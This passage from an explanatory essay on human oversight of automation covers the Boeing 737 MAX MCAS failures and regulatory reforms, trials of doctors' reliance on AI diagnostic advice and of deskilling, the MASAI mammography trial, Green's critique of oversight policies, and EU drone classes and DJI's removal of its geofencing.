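The two Lion Air crews and the Ethiopian Airlines crew all responded differently from the way Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Each alert had its own checklist, and the pilots had no indication in the cockpit of which to do first. The crew that survived worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, conflicting altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser.

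The fault was also hard to recognise as a "runaway". Boeing expected pilots to identify it from continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later, so the crew could easily think they had solved the problem.

According to research cited by the board, competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so the person responds late or in the wrong order. The Daily Herald quotes Clint Balog, who teaches human performance at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, as saying that some pilots stay focused under almost unlimited warnings. Testing only such pilots would give misleading results for everyone else.

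The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers should reassess every design that relies on an immediate and correct response from pilots, taking all the possible alerts into account. It also said the FAA should develop validated methods of testing assumptions about how pilots will respond, and require displays that help pilots find the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

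### Type ratings and differences training

Aviation has an unusually precise system for specifying what an operator must know. To fly a large airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft that requires a course and a practical test. A board of FAA specialists decides which type rating a new aircraft needs, and what training and checks its pilots must complete. All generations of the 737 share one type rating, so an NG pilot who moves to the MAX needs only "differences training". FAA guidance grades this by how much practice the differences call for:

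| Level | What the pilot needs | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| A | To know about a difference | Reading a bulletin or revised manual |
| B | To have a difference explained | Computer course, video or lecture |
| C | To practise using a system | Trainer that reproduces that system |
| D | To practise flying manoeuvres | Flight training device or simulator |
| E | To learn what is in effect a new aircraft | Full flight simulator or the aircraft itself, usually for a new type rating |

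The levels are a practical form of the IEEE's competence principle, since they link each feature of the machine to a type of training. But they work only if the maker tells the regulator about every feature that matters. A regulator with an incomplete description of a system may assign it to level B when it belongs at level D.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documents that one of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was to keep pilot training at Level B, which requires no simulator. Simulator training is expensive and takes pilots off passenger flights. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They planned to describe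 it outside the company as part of the existing speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser on the earlier 737 NG.

In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and raised the most it could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In the same month its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not know about the extension. Pilots of the earlier 737 NG then qualified for the MAX with a computer course that did not mention MCAS and that some finished in about an hour. In a settlement with the US Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

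The commercial aim therefore gave Boeing reasons both to make the MAX feel like the NG and not to explain to pilots how it had done so. Pilots could not develop calibrated competence with a function they had never heard of, because they could not learn its limits.

### A requirement that no longer depends on speed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it on the ground for 20 months. It did not leave any of the approvals for the MCAS changes to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, as it often does. The FAA lists these changes, among others:

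| | As first delivered | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS uses one | MCAS compares two and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Pushes again while the reading stays high | Pushes once, until the angle of attack has returned to low |
| Total movement | Can exceed what pilots can counter with the column | Stops while the column still gives enough control |
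| Alert that the sensors disagree | Works only if the airline chose an optional display | Works on every MAX |

A new requirement mattered more than any single change. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole system's safety analysis, they found a very unlikely computer fault, unrelated to the sensors, that would still have required a fast response. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts off a wrong command.

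Boeing and the FAA then tested the new design with four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, each with a captain and a first officer. The pilots varied in experience, and none was a manager or an examiner. Each crew faced at least four of seven scenarios, including a sensor that was off by 40 degrees and one that broke off at take-off, and nobody told them what to do. These tests were much closer to real operation than the original ones because the faults produced their normal alerts.

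Four crews were too few to show that problems were rare. Even if all four had coped perfectly, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 53%. The tests could still find a serious problem in the design. The FAA relied on the new requirement, its analysis of possible failures and more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator tests to show that problems were rare.

Pilot training needed its own evaluation. In March 2019 an FAA board tried an early version of the new software in simulators and provisionally concluded that pilots needed only ground training. The board compared the handling of the 737 NG with that of the MAX, both when MCAS was working and when a failure had switched it off. Its listed scenarios did not include MCAS acting on a false sensor reading, which was the fault in both crashes.

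In September 2020 regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union jointly evaluated the final training near London's Gatwick Airport. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes the participants as pilots from around the world with varied experience of the MAX. This time the regulators decided every MAX pilot needed simulator training as well as a ground course. In the simulator, pilots must recover from a stall with MCAS active, handle a runaway stabiliser, turn the trim wheel by hand and deal with a false sensor reading at take-off. The FAA made the training compulsory for US airline pilots and advised other countries to treat it as a minimum.

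With the new software, a failed sensor can still make the control column shake for the rest of the flight, and regulators disagreed about whether pilots should be allowed to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tested this in 42 simulated cases. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, one had to leave his seat, and pulling the wrong breaker created new hazards. The FAA rejected the procedure, but Canada and the European Union allowed it. Either decision was defensible, because the FAA's tests measured the risk of reaching for the breaker better than the benefit of stopping the shaking.

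### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilot. Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The Act also requires new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first, much as the NTSB had recommended.

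This last requirement soon came under the same commercial pressure as the original training. The 737 has an older type of alerting system, and Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by the December 2022 deadline. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions had similar cockpits. Congress exempted the two versions, but in return required improvements across the MAX fleet, including an additional check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning. The second improvement deals with the circuit breaker problem through design, so pilots don't have to unfasten their harnesses.

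The FAA already had a rule that cockpit equipment must help crews avoid, detect and manage errors, and it applied that rule to the revised MCAS. In August 2024 it issued a general rule on safety assessments, which mainly standardises how manufacturers analyse failures, including hidden ones. The new rule does not itself provide a validated way to measure pilots' reactions. Without one, a manufacturer and an investigator can disagree about whether an assumption about those reactions is realistic.

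### Whether the pilots were to blame

FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design by insisting that pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a general explanation of why such arguments appear after accidents. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

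One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up into a stall. The angle of attack was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned late, if at all, that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish adds that pilots' skills fade when automation does most of the flying, which the next section examines among doctors.

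Elish argues that "human error" usually means the error of the person at the controls, and rarely that of a designer or manager, though she does not deny that operators make mistakes. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have established the causes. The MAX only partly fits this pattern. Boeing first defended itself by pointing to the pilots, but after the second crash the blame quickly shifted to the company and the FAA.

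Others believe that better-trained crews would have coped. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that poor airmanship was the decisive failure. Although the US National Transportation Safety Board criticized Boeing, it also commented in 2022 that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The crew had left the engines at take-off power, and the rising speed made the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. The Lion Air crew that survived also showed that recovery was possible.

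That flight is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third pilot helped the crew, and crews normally have two. Most of the pilots who died had long experience on 737s. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours and the Lion Air first officer had over 4,200, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Almost all of these hours were on aircraft without MCAS, so they are weak evidence of how well the pilots could handle this fault. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator, but the regulators did not yet require it.

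Better training would probably have improved the crews' chances, and regulators accepted this when they made simulator sessions compulsory, but it would not have been enough with the original design. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond to the fault correctly within ten seconds. A manufacturer that sells thousands of aircraft also has to design for the few crews that respond incorrectly or too late.

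## Doctors who work with AI advice

A doctor who uses AI may receive its advice dozens of times a day and has to decide each time whether to accept it. This makes doctors easier to study than airline pilots, few of whom ever face a fault like the one in the 737 MAX. Researchers can mix wrong advice with right advice and count how often doctors follow each, much as in the test for warehouse supervisors in the first section.

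### Measuring reliance

The two basic measures are how often doctors are right when the advice is correct and how often they are right when it is wrong. It helps to record the doctor's own answer before showing the advice, because a doctor who agrees with the machine may have reached the same answer alone.

Suppose that a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Doctors finish with the right answer in a share *a* of the cases where the machine is right, and in a share *c* of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy with the machine is:

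(1 − e) × a + e × c

For example, doctors working alone might get 800 of 1,000 cases right. With advice from an AI, they might accept 95% of its correct answers.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Share of errors that doctors correct | Right answers, doctors with machine | Right answers, machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 725 | 700 |
| 300 | 50% | 815 | 700 |
| 100 | 20% | 875 | 900 |
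| 100 | 50% | 905 | 900 |
| 20 | 50% | 941 | 980 |

With the worst machine and a low rate of correction, the doctors do worse than they would alone. With the best machine, they do much better than they would alone, but worse than the machine would by itself. Even if they corrected all 20 of its errors, they would lose 49 right answers by rejecting good advice. Doctors improve on a machine only when the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they reject.

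### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time after a correct suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

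By the formula above, the two groups' overall accuracy would be about 62% and 71% with a machine that is wrong in 30% of cases, as this one was, and about 77% and 80% with a machine that is wrong in 5%. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy with a good machine could easily miss how much worse its junior staff are at catching errors. The drop in accuracy after wrong suggestions may be smaller in real clinics, because the error rate in the experiment was unusually high and no patient's health depended on the answers.

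An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained many more AI errors than usual, but the study supports testing how doctors perform when the AI misses something as well as when it flags something wrongly.

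Doctors also make these mistakes with human advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Planted errors after an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a preprint on a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

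The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the experimenters put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

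| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

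As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference may have arisen because the second group missed the benefit of good advice, not because bad advice harmed them.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, gives a rough idea of that benefit. In it, 58 doctors trained to use language models took a similar test. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the cases in the two trials were equally hard, doctors did better with flawed advice than they would have with no AI.

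The training may explain the large gain in the earlier trial. Goh and colleagues had given 50 doctors a similar test without such a course, and access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores (76% compared with 74%), although the model alone scored 92%. But the doctors in Pakistan started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve, and none of these trials compared trained doctors with untrained ones. It is therefore still unknown whether such courses produce calibrated competence. Testing this would require a trial that assigns the course itself at random.

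Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classification program could not reliably distinguish notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison could easily miss a few serious errors that doctors had accepted.

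### Confidence displays and committing first

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial of one remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

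The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families. These models probably found the planted errors unusually easy to detect, because the experimenters had inserted the errors into one model's advice and there was no reason to expect the other models to make them too. Language models may share some naturally occurring mistakes, so the light could be green when the advice is wrong. The trial tested both displays together, so it cannot show which one helped.

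Another remedy is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. But less deference does not always mean better diagnoses. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who committed first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

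The trial contained no planted errors, and the model alone scored close to 90%, so deferring to it usually helped. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's advice would probably compare better in a trial with more wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues also unexpectedly found that the AI's second opinion was not independent when doctors entered their own answers first. In that order, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's suggestions in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A better design would make the AI record its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

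None of these trials tested the effect of training doctors on cases where they learn afterwards that the AI was wrong. Pilots of the 737 MAX now get a form of this training in simulator sessions that include a false sensor reading.

### Skill when the machine is off

To overrule an AI system, a doctor needs skills that do not depend on it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to erode such skills. Designers automate as much as they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. People are poor at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom do the work by hand get worse at it. So the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant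 rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors will not have.

Colonoscopy offers a way to test this argument. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was on only on certain dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

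The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months or so before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. It seems unlikely that they lost so much skill in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts.

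The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so something else may have changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The difference in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Sánchez notes that seasonal changes or other differences between patients could still explain it. The rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. So there is little sign that the doctors missed the most dangerous growths, although the numbers are too small to rule it out.

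In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to schedule periods of work with the AI off, audit performance separately with and without it, and include AI literacy, now a legal duty in the EU, in training. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might learn to look for the AI's markings instead of growths.

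The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses. It also raised a problem for randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. If the same doctors treat both groups, and using AI makes them less careful without it, the control group does worse than it otherwise would and the AI looks more helpful than it is.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The figures below are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

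| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This does not contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

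The evidence on trainees is limited but partly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

### Why AI worked in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

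| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means readings per woman, the average fell from two to about 1.1, so roughly one mammogram in nine still had a second reader.

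Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the trial's final report, focuses on them. They are an important check on automation bias because more would probably have appeared if radiologists had read scans less carefully whenever the AI gave a low score. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that interval cancers did not rise by much. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would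 never have caused harm.

Several features of the workflow probably made the radiologists and the AI complementary. The AI decided which mammograms got a scarce second reading, but a radiologist still examined every mammogram, so a low score could not clear a woman on its own. The AI's marks were also easy to check by looking at the marked area. A written diagnosis from a language model is harder to check, because the doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this difference may be why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested it. MASAI compared whole workflows, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed.

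### Green's case against untested oversight

Governments often allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person reviews their output. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong advice and override right advice, and a legal duty to use judgement does not make them better at it. The policy still makes the algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. When the tool fails, the blame falls on the employee who approved its output rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that made it, which resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

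Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need approval to proceed.

He writes about government, but the argument applies to hospitals too. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also warns that human review assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Doctors may already be taking the blame. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

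Some critics would go further than Green and remove the doctor from certain decisions. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently does better than humans alone, it also does better than humans and AI together. This matches the last row of the example above, and in the earlier Pakistani trial the model alone outperformed the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. But the trials of language models used written cases with the relevant facts already collected. Much of the work with a real patient is finding out which facts matter, and these trials did not test whether a model can do that.

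There is a good case for keeping human oversight. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating almost half the time after a wrong suggestion. In the example, doctors who correct half the errors of a machine that is wrong 10% of the time improve on it slightly. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, whereas one AI product may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre mentions the objection that an unsupervised, biased AI system could make errors on a massive scale. A patient can also question a doctor and hold them responsible. MASAI shows that a system with human readers can produce excellent results, although the trial had no AI-only group.

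Most of this is compatible with Green's proposal, because he wants evidence that oversight works and does not want to abolish it. A hospital could plant errors, including missed findings, among routine cases and reveal each one as soon as the doctor has committed to an answer, before it affects a patient. Suppose doctors pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors caught is at least 80%. Doctors who caught 27 of 30 errors would fail, because the interval runs from about 74% to 97%, while those who caught 90 of 100 would pass, with an interval from about 82% to 95%.

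The planted errors would have to be rare, or doctors would become more suspicious than in normal work. If 2% of cases contained a planted error, a test with 100 errors would need 5,000 cases. A large screening service could collect that many cases quickly, but a small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

Even doctors who passed would not notice every kind of failure. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model without realising that it missed two-thirds of cases, because each doctor saw only a few patients at a time. So someone with the authority to switch the system off also has to compare its output with patients' outcomes across the whole hospital.

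## Graded pilot tests and no-fly limits for small drones

Anyone can buy a small drone and fly it the same afternoon, without the years of training that doctors and airline pilots need. The European Union therefore grades both the drone and its pilot. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sorts drones into classes by weight and function. Its companion, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), sets how close to other people each class may fly and what its pilot must know. The details below are those in force on 1 May 2025.

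### Five classes and two examinations

The "open" category is for drones under 25 kg that normally stay within the pilot's sight and within 120 m of the ground, away from crowds. These flights need no permission in advance. Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, need authorisation based on a risk assessment. A drone that carries passengers must be certified, and so must the organisation that operates it.

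| Class | Main limits on the drone | Distance from uninvolved people | Pilot's examination | Who checks the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g, at most 19 m/s | May fly over individuals, never over crowds | None | Maker |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules transferred to a person's head; at most 19 m/s | No planned flight over them | 40 questions online | Independent body |
| C2 | Under 4 kg, with a low-speed mode | 30 m, or 5 m in low-speed mode | 40 questions online, solo practice, then at least 30 more questions | Independent body |
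| C3 | Under 25 kg and under 3 m across | Nobody at risk within flying range, and 150 m from built-up or recreational areas | 40 questions online | Independent body |
| C4 | Under 25 kg, almost no automatic flight | As for C3 | 40 questions online | Maker |

Suppose a roofer buys a 3 kg drone with a C2 label to inspect chimneys. She registers as an operator, reads the instructions, takes an online course and passes the first examination. She may then fly only under the C3 distances, so she cannot yet inspect a house. She practises alone in open country, declares that she has done this, and passes a second examination on weather, the drone's performance and ways to reduce the risk to people below. After that she may inspect houses if the drone stays at least 30 m from any passer-by. In low-speed mode she may fly as close as 5 m, once she has considered the weather, the drone's performance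 and how well the area is closed off. The householder may stand closer after hearing the risks and explicitly agreeing to them.

Her certificate would not let her fly a 10 kg C3 drone near houses, because drones in that class must stay away from them whoever is flying. The same applies to an unlabelled 3 kg drone sold before 2024, even if it is as good as a new C2 drone, because nobody has checked it against the C2 requirements. She could have flown a 240 g C0 drone over passers-by without taking either examination. The principle is similar to the IEEE's recommendation to limit the functions available to novices, although the EU mostly limits where a drone may fly.

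The examinations test knowledge more than skill. The pass mark is 75% of the total, so a candidate can get ten of the 40 questions in the first examination wrong. If the questions are spread evenly over the nine subjects, each subject gets four or five, and a candidate could get every question on airspace restrictions wrong and still pass. No examiner watches open-category pilots fly, and the pilots themselves declare that they have completed the solo practice, whereas the novices in the eye-screening trial had to document photographing ten people.

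### What the drone does to protect people

A C0 drone must be unable to climb more than 120 m above its take-off point. Makers of C1, C2 and C3 drones may instead fit a height limit that the pilot can adjust. With either kind of limit, the pilot still has to judge the drone's height, because the legal limit is measured from the nearest point of the earth's surface. If a pilot launches a C0 drone from an 80 m cliff and flies it well out over the sea at 100 m above the cliff top, it is within its built-in limit but 60 m above the legal one.

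Low-speed mode caps a C2 drone at 3 m/s, which reduces the risk of flying into someone. At that speed a 4 kg drone has about 18 joules of kinetic energy and takes ten seconds to cover 30 m, which gives people time to move. But if it loses power 20 m up, it hits the ground with nearly 800 joules, ignoring air resistance. The risk of it falling on someone depends on where the pilot chooses to fly, which is a good reason for the second examination.

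Remote identification is a radio signal that works like a number plate. A C1, C2 or C3 drone broadcasts its operator's registration number, its serial number, position and height, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Ordinary mobile devices can receive the signal. It cannot stop a flight, but it can help the police find the pilot, so it may deter people who expect someone to check. The identification system must also resist tampering, and C2 and C3 drones need a control link protected against unauthorised access. Most of the other features protect against mistakes, but these two requirements also make deliberate misuse harder.

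Geo-awareness compares the drone's position with a map of restricted zones, using data from national authorities. The European Commission requires a C1, C2 or C3 drone to warn the pilot when it may be about to enter such a zone, but does not require the drone to stop itself from entering. A manufacturer may add a function that blocks entry, provided that it does not make the flight unsafe and the pilot can see what is happening.

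For C1 to C3 drones, an independent organisation, called a notified body, examines the design or the maker's quality system. Makers can assess C0 and C4 drones themselves if they have applied the published European standards. The assessment must cover "all intended and foreseeable operating conditions". A notified body can confirm that a warning appears in the right place, and the pilot test can show that a pilot has studied airspace restrictions. Neither measures how often pilots turn back when they see the warning, which is the figure that matters most in choosing between a warning and a block.

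### How a block differs from a warning

DJI, a Chinese company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market by one estimate, used to block its drones from flying in some zones. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, slowed down and hovered if it reached the edge of one in flight, and landed automatically if it got inside. Some users could apply to DJI to have a zone unlocked, which resembles the access tiers of some AI models.

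A warning helps people who do not know about a restriction. A block also stops people who know and do not care, but it delays those with permission, and it works only if the drone has an up-to-date map. Suppose 1,000 people try to take off in a restricted zone, of whom 900 have made a mistake, 40 are ignoring the rule, and 60 have permission. If 95% of the mistaken pilots heed a warning, 85 unauthorised flights go ahead and nobody with permission is delayed. If DJI blocks the zone but 5% of drones have an old map, only 47 unauthorised flights go ahead, but 57 authorised ones are delayed.

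If only half of the mistaken pilots heeded the warning, 490 unauthorised flights would go ahead, and the case for a block would be much stronger. The choice between a warning and a block also depends on who has permission to fly, because delaying a rescue team matters more than delaying a wedding photographer.

### DJI removes its no-fly zones

DJI introduced its no-fly zones voluntarily in 2013. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, it announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and keep them away from more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). A bill to require such location limits, known as geofencing, in every drone sold in the United States stalled later that year (Fortune, 2015).

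DJI began to replace the blocks with warnings in January 2024, first in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. In the United States the change took effect on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) said it was returning control to drone operators, in line with the principle that the operator bears final responsibility.

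DJI also gave practical reasons for replacing its old geofencing system. Regulators had more than a decade in which to make geofencing compulsory and chose remote identification, automated flight approvals and training instead. DJI's old map did not always match official US data. Pilots who already had official approval, including some who worked for emergency services, still had to wait for DJI to review their requests by hand. These are reasonable objections, though a better map and faster unlocking would have dealt with several of them. DJI also maintains that the system was always a tool for education rather than enforcement, which is hard to accept because it could stop a drone from taking off.

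Critics replied that many pilots do not know the rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who wrote of "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget adds that users can switch off remote identification on drones under 250 g, so it is weakest as a replacement for geofencing on the lightest drones. An article in Commercial UAV News accepts much of DJI's case but disputes its claim that remote identification makes enforcement much easier. It argues that the technology has limits and that many owners of older drones probably do not comply.

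Who is responsible for a flight is a separate question from how to prevent a dangerous one. The roofer can be fully responsible for where she flies and still benefit from a drone that will not take off beside a runway. DJI's argument about responsibility establishes whom to punish, but it does not show that a warning prevents as many dangerous flights as a block.

### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025 a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision made a fist-sized hole in the wing and grounded the aircraft for about five days (Firehouse, *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire*). The pilot had launched the drone, a DJI Mini 3 Pro, from the roof of a parking structure (AIN (2025)). KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports that he wanted to see the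 fire damage and lost sight of the drone, and that the authorities found no sign that he meant to hit the aircraft. In September a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines (KESQ, *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025)).

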